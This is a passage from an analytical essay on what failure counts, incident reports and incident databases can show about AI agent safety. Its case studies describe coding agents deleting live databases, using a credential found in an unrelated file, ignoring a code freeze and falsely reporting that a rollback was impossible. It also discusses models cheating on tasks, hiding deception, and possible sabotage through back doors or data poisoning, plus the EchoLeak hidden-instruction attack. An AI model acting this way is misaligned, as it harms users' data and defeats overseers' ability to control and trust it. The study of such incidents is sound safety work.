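Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further than Reason and questions whether failure is the right thing to count. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, issues commands based on its picture of the process, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. Accidents happen when the controls do not keep the system within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken.

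This describes the shop's accident well. The agent had outdated information about the database from the settings file, and no feedback corrected it before the deletion. The password worked, the scaffold passed on the command as designed, and the database carried it out.

Leveson also doubts that an accident has one true cause. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, a chart that labelled Rozo with an R, poor feedback from the computer, gaps in the airline's training, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each is enough to explain the sequence of events, so which one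 an investigator chooses may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

Leveson defines risk by the strength of a system's controls rather than by the probability of failure, which would leave little use for failure counts. But a company choosing between two models for the same well-controlled agent still needs to know which will cause less harm. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make a related point about engineers who reject probabilities for design faults and want better practices instead. Nobody can tell which practices are better without asking how often the resulting systems have accidents. Leveson's argument is strongest against inferring a cause from a failure count, and much weaker against comparing systems whose controls are known to be alike.

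### The rule of three

Often there are no failures to count. Suppose an agent has worked through n independent sessions without harm, and each session had the same unknown chance p of causing it. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest plausible value of p, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

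p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 300,000 harmless sessions put the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm at 3/300,000, or one in 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. The bound is useful, but a service that ran a million sessions a day at that rate would still cause ten harms a day.

A single accident changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, which raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 in 100,000. A record with one incident and a record with none are therefore similar evidence about the rate of harm, although the public may see the two models as entirely different.

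Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayes' rule. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a period t₀ without failure, should put the chance of getting through a further period t at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any clean period, the next period of the same length therefore has a 50% chance of being clean too. The agent with 300,000 harmless sessions has only a 23% chance of completing the next million without causing harm.

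### Why testing cannot show very low rates

These formulas are discouraging when a failure would be catastrophic. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But an observer with no prior opinion would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds that the next billion would also be failure-free.

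Testing many copies of a system at once does not make very low failure rates practical to measure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

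Any further confidence has to come from what the observer believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours from the start. Such a belief could come from the developer's past record. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand, and all n systems it has produced were good, the chance that the next one will be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11 in 12, which is far below the confidence an aircraft needs and still assumes that the new system resembles the old ones.

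*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for programs that can be tested much faster than they would run in real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, and that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. These tests still leave doubts, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

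One advantage AI agents have over aircraft is that a popular agent can complete 300,000 sessions very quickly. A bound of one in 100,000 may be good enough for common harms such as deleted files, but it is far too loose for a catastrophe that must not happen even once in a billion sessions.

### When a clean record misleads

Even the modest bound depends on assumptions that agents often break.

The most obvious assumption is that future use will resemble past use. Leveson notes that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its surroundings, as the online shop's accident followed a change to one line of a settings file. Past sessions also stop being a reliable guide to future ones when the model is replaced by a new version.

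The sessions must also be independent. Suppose the 300,000 sessions come from 300 companies, each of which ran the agent 1,000 times with a single setup of its own, and that the setup alone determines whether the agent does harm. There are then only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 3/300, so one setup in a hundred could still be dangerous.

Backups can also fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that check one another, each failing about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If two actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and would probably never see it happen. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions made the same mistakes much more often than they would have if they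 had failed independently. An AI company that uses copies of one model to monitor each other has the same problem, since whatever misleads the agent may mislead the monitor too.

Failure counts leave out harm that nobody notices. If people detect only a tenth of harmful sessions, the bound becomes ten times higher, or one in 10,000 for the same 300,000 sessions. People tend to notice a deleted database, but they may miss a subtle security flaw in a program, at least until somebody exploits it.

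Finally, a model may behave badly only in rare conditions. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Suppose a model always causes harm in a situation that arises in one session in a million. It has a 74% chance of not encountering that situation in 300,000 sessions. The rule of three still holds, because one in a million is below the bound. But if a new product makes the situation routine, the rate of harm will jump without any change in the model. The same pattern would appear if a model deliberately held back until it had a good opportunity to cause harm.

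### Weeks without a major incident

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, used a clean record as evidence in March 2026. Anthropic had argued in a report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, which it defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use "for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". METR (2026) had included the same sentence in its review of an earlier draft.

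The inference has some support, because members of the public use a model in ways that no tester would think of. METR's main worry about Anthropic's own tests was that the model might recognise them as tests and behave better as a result, and that worry applies less to ordinary use. If Opus 4.6 had often caused large and visible harm, or had a striking new ability that was easy to bring out, somebody would probably have noticed within weeks. The record is evidence that conspicuous disasters were rare in the uses people had made of the model so far.

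A clean record is much weaker evidence about sabotage. Anthropic's report considers eight ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, including deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding back doors in code to help later models, and poisoning the training data of future models. Several of these would happen inside an AI company, where public use wouldn't reveal them, and a clean record is little reassurance if the model is good at concealment.

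METR's own findings also show that a model can misbehave often and still have a clean record. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR also found low-severity misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed, and suspected that there was more. Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, covered only 10%, and METR recommended raising that to nearly 100%.

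Anthropic had also tried to test whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but still at least once in a large deployment. The model did badly, but Anthropic thought it had failed to draw out the model's full ability and had no confidence in the result.

Anthropic's report also relied on past success, arguing that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that dangerous goals were very unlikely. METR replied that the changes in scale and training might be too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong reassurance. Littlewood and Strigini identified the same weakness in arguments from a developer's track record. METR rightly used the weeks of deployment only to raise its confidence in a conclusion it had other reasons to hold, not as proof that the model was aligned.

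### What automated driving has done better

Makers of driverless cars face the same statistical problem, but they have the great advantage of being able to measure exposure in miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

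Researchers can get answers sooner by counting more common types of crash. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver. At the national death rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths could not have shown that the cars kill fewer people. Injuries are far more common than deaths, and the study found significantly fewer injury crashes than expected from a benchmark of human drivers. The researchers took their benchmark from the areas where Waymo operates and from similar kinds of road, because a comparison with all American driving would also have reflected differences in how safe the roads are.

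This is much better evidence than a list of crashes or a few weeks without a crash, because it has a known exposure, a comparison group, and an outcome that happens often enough to count.

Waymo's crash record is evidence about its whole driving service. That service includes neural networks, sensors, detailed maps, conventional software, maintenance crews and remote staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. The company also decides where the cars may go and in what weather. The same networks could have a very different crash rate in a car with cheaper sensors or in a city that Waymo has never mapped, and a mediocre network could have a low crash rate if the rest of the system made up for its weaknesses. A passenger deciding whether to get in doesn't need to separate these contributions, but someone who wanted to put the network in another car would have to test it there.

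## What a single incident report can show

A report of one deleted database lacks the known exposure and the comparison group that Waymo's researchers had. The account usually comes from someone who was harmed by the event or might be blamed for it. What the report can show depends first on which records support it.

### The records an explanation needs

Ezell and colleagues describe a chain of causes made up of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Because this chain only produces hypotheses, they also list the records that could test them. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffold. System documentation covers how the developer built and changed the system. Tool information covers what each tool could access and what state it was in.

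| Type of factor | What may have gone wrong | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| System | training data, training methods, system prompt, scaffold | documentation, change logs, logs of the scaffold's parts |
| Contextual | unclear task, excessive access, false or missing information | user's prompts, outside content the agent read, tool permissions and settings |
| Cognitive error | the agent overlooked, misunderstood or misjudged something, or carried out a sound plan badly | the model's written reasoning, replies and actions |

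Records of the model's reasoning and actions can help with all three types, and little else in the logs helps with the third. Developers and deployers usually hold these records and seldom publish them. The public therefore has the least evidence about whether the model was confused, careless or disobedient, which is what people most want to know.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what incident reports can leave out. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories show that the scaffold didn't filter out the malicious text, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for a request from its user or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

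Even complete records may not show what caused an incident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had all its own records and could still say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. A model's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its action. In other cases, the records may have been deleted or never kept. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept nothing under its agreements with some customers.

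### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, lost its database to a deletion on Friday, April 24, 2026. Its founder described the loss the next day in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a credential didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a "volume", a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for an access token (a password for programs), found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request that deleted the volume, and the live database on it, in nine seconds.

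Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane, who had created the token to add and remove web domains, says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one project or environment, and that this token had access to the whole account. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists restricts which operations its holder may perform, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest route through Railway's set-up process led to a token with too much access.

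They also disagree about the backups. According to Crane, Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps emergency copies at another site. Crane's post, which says three months of reservations were lost, was out of date within days. Railway's chief executive told Crane the following Monday that the data was back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored it "apparently in full".

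Crane published the deletion command and the agent's later explanation of it, but not the session, so the exact wording of the task, Cursor's approval settings and the model's reasoning before the deletion are unknown. Two news articles also contain errors. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* calls it Railway's code editor. A separate company makes Cursor, so a reader of either article would hold the wrong company responsible for the scaffold.

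### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than a week building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and instructed the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. According to Fortune (2025), the agent nevertheless wiped live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) gives the command as `npm run db:push`. Developers typically use a script of that name to make a database's structure match their program's code.

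The agent could reach the live records because Replit had not automatically separated development databases from live ones. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to introduce that separation.

In this case the backups worked, but the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY quotes Lemkin as saying that the rollback did work, while Fortune says he recovered the data manually. LatestLY's headline calls the agent's message a lie. Masad said that the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation, which could explain the false statement without any intention to deceive.

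How much the agent deleted is also uncertain. Masad confirmed that it had deleted live data. Yet Lemkin later told Fortune that the mistake had been to believe the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and that challenging it would have shown this was wrong. Lemkin may have meant only that the loss was reversible.

Neither Fortune nor LatestLY names the model inside Replit's agent, so their readers cannot use the incident as evidence about any particular model. It is also unknown whether Lemkin's freeze instruction was still in the model's input when the model generated the command. Scaffolds often shorten or summarise long sessions, so the scaffold may have removed it.

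### A personal website, July 2026

In late July 2026 an anonymous developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had emptied the live database of a personal website. According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the developer was reworking some pages and had connected the agent directly to the live database, with permission to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent was therefore doing roughly the kind of work its user had authorised, unlike the PocketOS agent.

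The agent ran a command in Prisma, a database management tool, that compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the scratch copy, so Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from an outdated set of instructions. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two of them disappeared because they weren't in the outdated instructions.

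*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog, attributes such accidents to a fault in the tool's design. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and its documentation could only warn users not to enter the same address for the shadow database and the main one. The company had already added a check for AI agents, described in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, but it covered a different command, whose stated purpose is to reset a database.

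Backups restored only part of the data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. It is unknown why the backups were incomplete or how the model reasoned. According to Antipov's headline, the model confused the live environment with a test environment. The command is equally consistent with the model having correctly identified the live database but overlooked that Prisma would wipe the database at whatever address it received. A prominent "live" label on the database might prevent the first error but would not prevent the second.

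### Who gets the blame

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), their spending, was interrupted. Amazon and its critics agree that the interruption affected one region in mainland China, that an engineer had been using Amazon's coding agent Kiro, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

The dispute is about the cause. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026) cites four unnamed people who said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They put the interruption at 13 hours. No second person had approved the changes, although Amazon normally required this. Amazon replied that the event was brief and resulted from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not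 AI". In that reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and it has not published its internal review.

The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about a second incident. The newspaper reported that another Amazon AI tool had caused one, and quoted Amazon as blaming user error "in both instances". Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson partly resolved the contradiction by telling GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

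Amazon's explanation of the December interruption is probably true, because narrower permissions would have prevented it, but it may not be complete. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Even if that's true, to clear Kiro, Amazon would have to show that an engineer with the same permissions would have been about as likely to delete a working environment. It told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

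Blaming the user can protect a vendor. Amazon sells coding agents as well as using them, and GeekWire notes that this makes stories of AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome. Amazon also employed the user and was responsible for the permissions. After the incident, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the timing of this change "sits uneasily" with the claim of user error. The new rule supports Amazon's view that access was the problem, but it also suggests that the company was as much at fault as the engineer.

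The critics had interests too. Some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times were sceptical of AI tools, and the company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use them every week.

In March 2026 Amazon's retail business held a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the outages' common features. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that the reference to AI was removed from the document before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the outages involved AI and that the cause of that outage was unrelated to AI. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to protect the tools from blame, and an outsider who saw only the final document wouldn't know that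 an earlier version had mentioned AI.

Blaming the model can protect a deployer or a supplier in the same way. Abdelwahab writes that Railway had already built many protections and that the agent "skipped past them". But the agent used Railway's own interface, and until that week, deletions through it took effect immediately and could not be undone. Crane criticises Cursor and Railway at length but says much less about PocketOS's decision to rely on one company for both its data and its backups. By contrast, Nolan reports that an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, blamed himself when Claude Code deleted his website's live database. He had made a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, and said he had relied too much on the agent.

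All these people may be naming real causes, since an accident usually has several. Their statements deserve the most weight when they go against the speaker's own interest. Abdelwahab's concession about tokens is therefore more persuasive than the complaint about the agent, and Masad's admission that a development agent should never have been able to delete live data is good evidence that Replit's design was at fault.

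### Why a confession is weak evidence

The agent's "confession" attracted more attention than any other part of the PocketOS story. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

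When asked about its actions in an incident, a model relies mainly on the session transcript, which an investigator could also read. Its answer is therefore closer to an interpretation of the transcript than to a witness's memory. A human confession is persuasive partly because the person remembers the act and has something to lose by admitting it, and neither reason clearly applies to a model.

The way a user asks an agent to explain itself can also shape the explanation. Ezell and colleagues note that people often give positive feedback to answers that are agreeable rather than correct, and that training on this feedback encourages flattery. A user who has just lost a database and demands an explanation will probably get an admission of guilt. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes one that begins "You're right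 to be angry". Tom's Hardware also reports that someone prompted the agent in the Replit case to score its own bad behaviour, and it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. The agent also said it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a log of its commands could not confirm that it felt panic.

Some confessions contain errors that a reader can find. Replit's agent claimed to have destroyed every version of a database that Lemkin then restored. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule it said it had broken, which prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. But the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's interface, so the rule didn't literally cover the deletion, though the deletion may have gone against its spirit. Mallett also used a headline that the agent "apologized", but the text Crane published contains no apology.

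A model's confession has a likelihood ratio near 1 if the model would produce much the same confession whatever caused the incident. A model that had misread a label, one that had knowingly taken a risk, and one whose scaffold had cut off a warning could all write "I should have checked". An investigator could test this by showing the model a transcript in which somebody else ran the command that caused the harm, then asking the model why it ran that command. If the model confessed to that too, its confession in the real case would be very weak evidence of the cause.

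Confessions still have some use because they can suggest what to look for. For example, the PocketOS agent said it had not read Railway's documentation, which is easy to check against a full log. The website agent's confession is more informative because it is one example of a model disclosing harm promptly. According to Antipov, the agent interrupted its routine updates to report that it had destroyed the database, apparently before the developer had asked. The tables were empty, so the report was accurate about the damage. The agent also said the fault was its own, but this adds little because Prisma's design and the developer's decision to give the agent unrestricted access to a live database were also causes.

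### Judging a decision by its result

People who read about an accident already know how it ended, and this affects how they judge the decision that led to it. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies of this effect with undergraduates. Participants read about medical decisions and gambles for money that other people had made under uncertainty, and learned how each had turned out. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but it killed 8% of patients. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

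Participants rated the quality of the decision-maker's thinking, the decision-maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave better ratings after good outcomes than after bad ones, though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. With the gambles, they even rated the thinking more highly when the option the person had turned down would have done badly. Participants who were asked said they should not take outcomes into account, but they did so anyway.

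The participants were students judging people, so the size of the effect may differ when the public judges AI agents. Still, the effect could easily occur in the PocketOS case. On Saturday, Crane thought three months of bookings were gone, but Railway recovered the data on Monday. The recovery depended on Railway's emergency backups, so it is no reason to think better of the model's decision to delete the volume.

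A reasonable objection to applying these experiments to incident reports is that someone reading a news story knows much less than the participants did. Baron and Hershey gave participants all the information the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the outcome. For a news reader, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision, because bad decisions lead to harm more often than good ones. The mistake is to keep counting the outcome as evidence after learning what information the model had and what it did. Someone who has the transcript should judge the command by what was in the model's input at the time, and should reach the same verdict whether or not the database turned out to be live.

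### What one report can establish

One reliable report that a system did something is enough to refute a claim that it never could, however many earlier sessions went well. When Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion, the executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had tests for this. The deletion showed that the tests had missed at least one way of doing it. The Replit case shows that telling an agent about a freeze does not guarantee that it will comply.

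A report can also set a lower bound on capability, which depends on how difficult the agent's own actions were and has little to do with how much damage followed. The PocketOS agent found a credential that nobody had pointed it to, worked out that the credential might give it access to Railway's interface, and wrote a valid request. This shows that Opus 4.6 in Cursor can do these things. The website incident also destroyed a whole database, but it demonstrates much less ability because the agent supplied the wrong address and Prisma deleted the data.

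The lower bound holds only if the report is true and the agent acted without decisive help or luck. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Its source was a Reddit post that the user has since deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the same incident but cites TechRadar, so it isn't independent confirmation. The bound also applies to the whole agent, and the same model might not be able to do the same thing in a scaffold that gave it no way to search files or send requests.

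One failure can't show the upper limit of what a model can do. Opus 5 gave Prisma the wrong address once, but it might have avoided the error in another session, or if it had been told to read the documentation first. Replit's agent was wrong about rollbacks, but it might have been right if it had had the right documents. To show that a model can't do something, testers have to give it a good set-up and many attempts, and even then they may have missed the prompt that would have worked.

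Readers also can't tell from a single incident report how often a model causes that kind of harm. Suppose one model deletes a live database in one session in a million and handles ten million relevant sessions a month. It will cause about ten such accidents a month, so the public will almost certainly hear about it. Another model deletes a live database in one session in 10,000 but handles only 1,000 sessions a month. It is a hundred times more dangerous per session, yet it has about a 90% chance of causing no accidents that month. A reader who knows only that the first model deleted a database and the second did not would wrongly conclude that the second is safer.

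Motive is the hardest thing to establish, partly because one incident can contain several acts. If the PocketOS agent believed that the volume belonged to the staging environment, deleting the live database was a mistake. But the agent also took a token from an unrelated file and used it for something nobody had requested. It may have assumed that it could use any credential it could read, which would be another mistake, or it may have recognised that PocketOS would object and gone ahead, which would be misalignment. As with the online shop's deletion, the command alone doesn't show which it was.

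## What incident databases and user reports can show

A single report cannot show how often a model causes harm. Several organisations now publish collections of AI incidents, which help identify the kinds of failure that recur. However, the number of incidents in a collection depends on what people notice, report and search for, as well as on what AI systems do.

### How the collections gather cases

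Volunteers supply most of the material in the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news article, legal filing or social media post, and editors decide whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. They then group all reports of the same event under one number. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in March 2025, with between 1 and 58 reports each. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 about a year later. It also found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

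The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents in it, six times as many as in the AI Incident Database, plus 5,312 hazards. Some of the difference comes from double counting. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can be counted as a new incident.

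The monitor also counts stories about trends. One entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study of nearly 700 cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and trend stories, they were left with three individual cases.

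Human editors also have trouble counting incidents, because AI harms don't come in natural units. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. Similarly, if one fault in a coding agent wiped the files of 50 customers, an editor could record 1 incident or 50 for that model.

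Most entries contain little that would help identify a cause. An entry for July 2026 in the AI Incident Database, for example, gives a date and an editor's name, and links to four reports, including a Reuters story and a UK AI Security Institute report on agents' behaviour during cybersecurity testing. A reader who wants to know what permissions an agent had must look in the linked reports, which may not mention them. Richards and colleagues note that critics have found too little technical detail in press coverage to identify causes. The editors have tried to add detail by recording official responses from developers and deployers, but only 5.8% of incidents added since they began doing so have one.

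### Six filters between a harm and a count

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Filter | What has to happen | How an agent's harm could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody is able to notice the harm | The agent writes a security flaw that nobody finds |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | Managers blame the engineer whose account the agent used |
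| Recording | A record exists and survives | The logs expire after 30 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | A contract forbids the customer to discuss it |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only report is a little-read post in Portuguese |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A backup prevented any loss, and the database excludes near misses |

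A harm's chance of appearing in the database is the product of its chances at the six filters, so moderate differences at each can produce a large difference in the total. Suppose one model is popular with independent developers and another with banks, and each causes 1,000 incidents. For both models, 90% of incidents pass the detection, recording and scope filters and 50% pass capture. But the developers attribute 90% of the harms they detect to the AI and disclose 20% of those they have recorded, while the banks attribute 60% and disclose 2%. The developers' model will have

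1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 66 entries,

and the banks' model will have

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 4.

The developers' model therefore appears 15 times as harmful as the banks' model, although the two have done equal harm.

Companies probably disclose only a small fraction of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents themselves.

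Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harms to well-resourced, English-speaking people, and to miss slow harms spread over many people. If they are right, these databases are more likely to include an agent that wipes a start-up's database in nine seconds than one that makes slightly wrong entries in a company's accounts for a year, even if the wrong entries cost more. The many deletions in incident databases are therefore weak evidence that deletion is the most common or most costly thing agents do wrong.

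Incident counts can still reasonably be used to measure change if a database captures a constant share of incidents. If it always captures 5%, a doubling of its total means that incidents have doubled. Mengesha and colleagues argue for using trends this way, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. The filters on what gets reported must also stay fixed, and they may not if journalists become more interested in AI agents or companies stop talking to the press. Even a real doubling of incidents could come from doubled exposure. Without an assumption about how many incidents go unreported, limits of the kind Manski proposed would be too wide to rank two models.

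### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

Some collections cover only agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent, in METR's judgement, deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection).

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
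| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR found its 24 public cases of model misbehavior by having an AI agent search public documents, and then included every individual incident that a document described in enough detail. A company that published no such descriptions could not appear among the cases, whatever its models had done. The cases therefore don't show how often each developer's models misbehave, even though seven times as many involve Anthropic's models as OpenAI's and none involve any other developer's.

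A developer also has to find an incident before it can publish it. If Anthropic followed METR's advice to extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%, it might find ten times as many incidents without any change in its models. If it then published them, its models would look ten times worse. Ranking developers by these numbers gives them a reason to monitor and publish less.

Comparing models from the same developer removes only some of this bias. Of the 21 cases from Anthropic, 13 involve Mythos Preview, 7 involve Opus 4.7 and 1 involves Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have misbehaved more often, and Anthropic's staff may also have given it longer tasks and wider access, or written more about it. The catalogue has no usage figures that could separate these explanations.

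The 18 cases from METR's own evaluations are also a selection, not a full count. METR says it found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and, after a quick review, kept only those it considered most interesting. It also says that many public descriptions contained so little information that they were hard to grade and interpret, and that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

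Of the 44 documented incidents METR examined, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent did something that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That is true of these cases, but an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be the least likely to appear in a catalogue of documented incidents, so the finding is little evidence that monitoring would catch every case.

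METR included only cases that it considered deliberate, so researchers can't use its catalogue to estimate what share of harmful acts are deliberate. The catalogue can show that agents from leading developers have sometimes knowingly exceeded their instructions and concealed doing so, and it gives other researchers specific behaviours to test for.

### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

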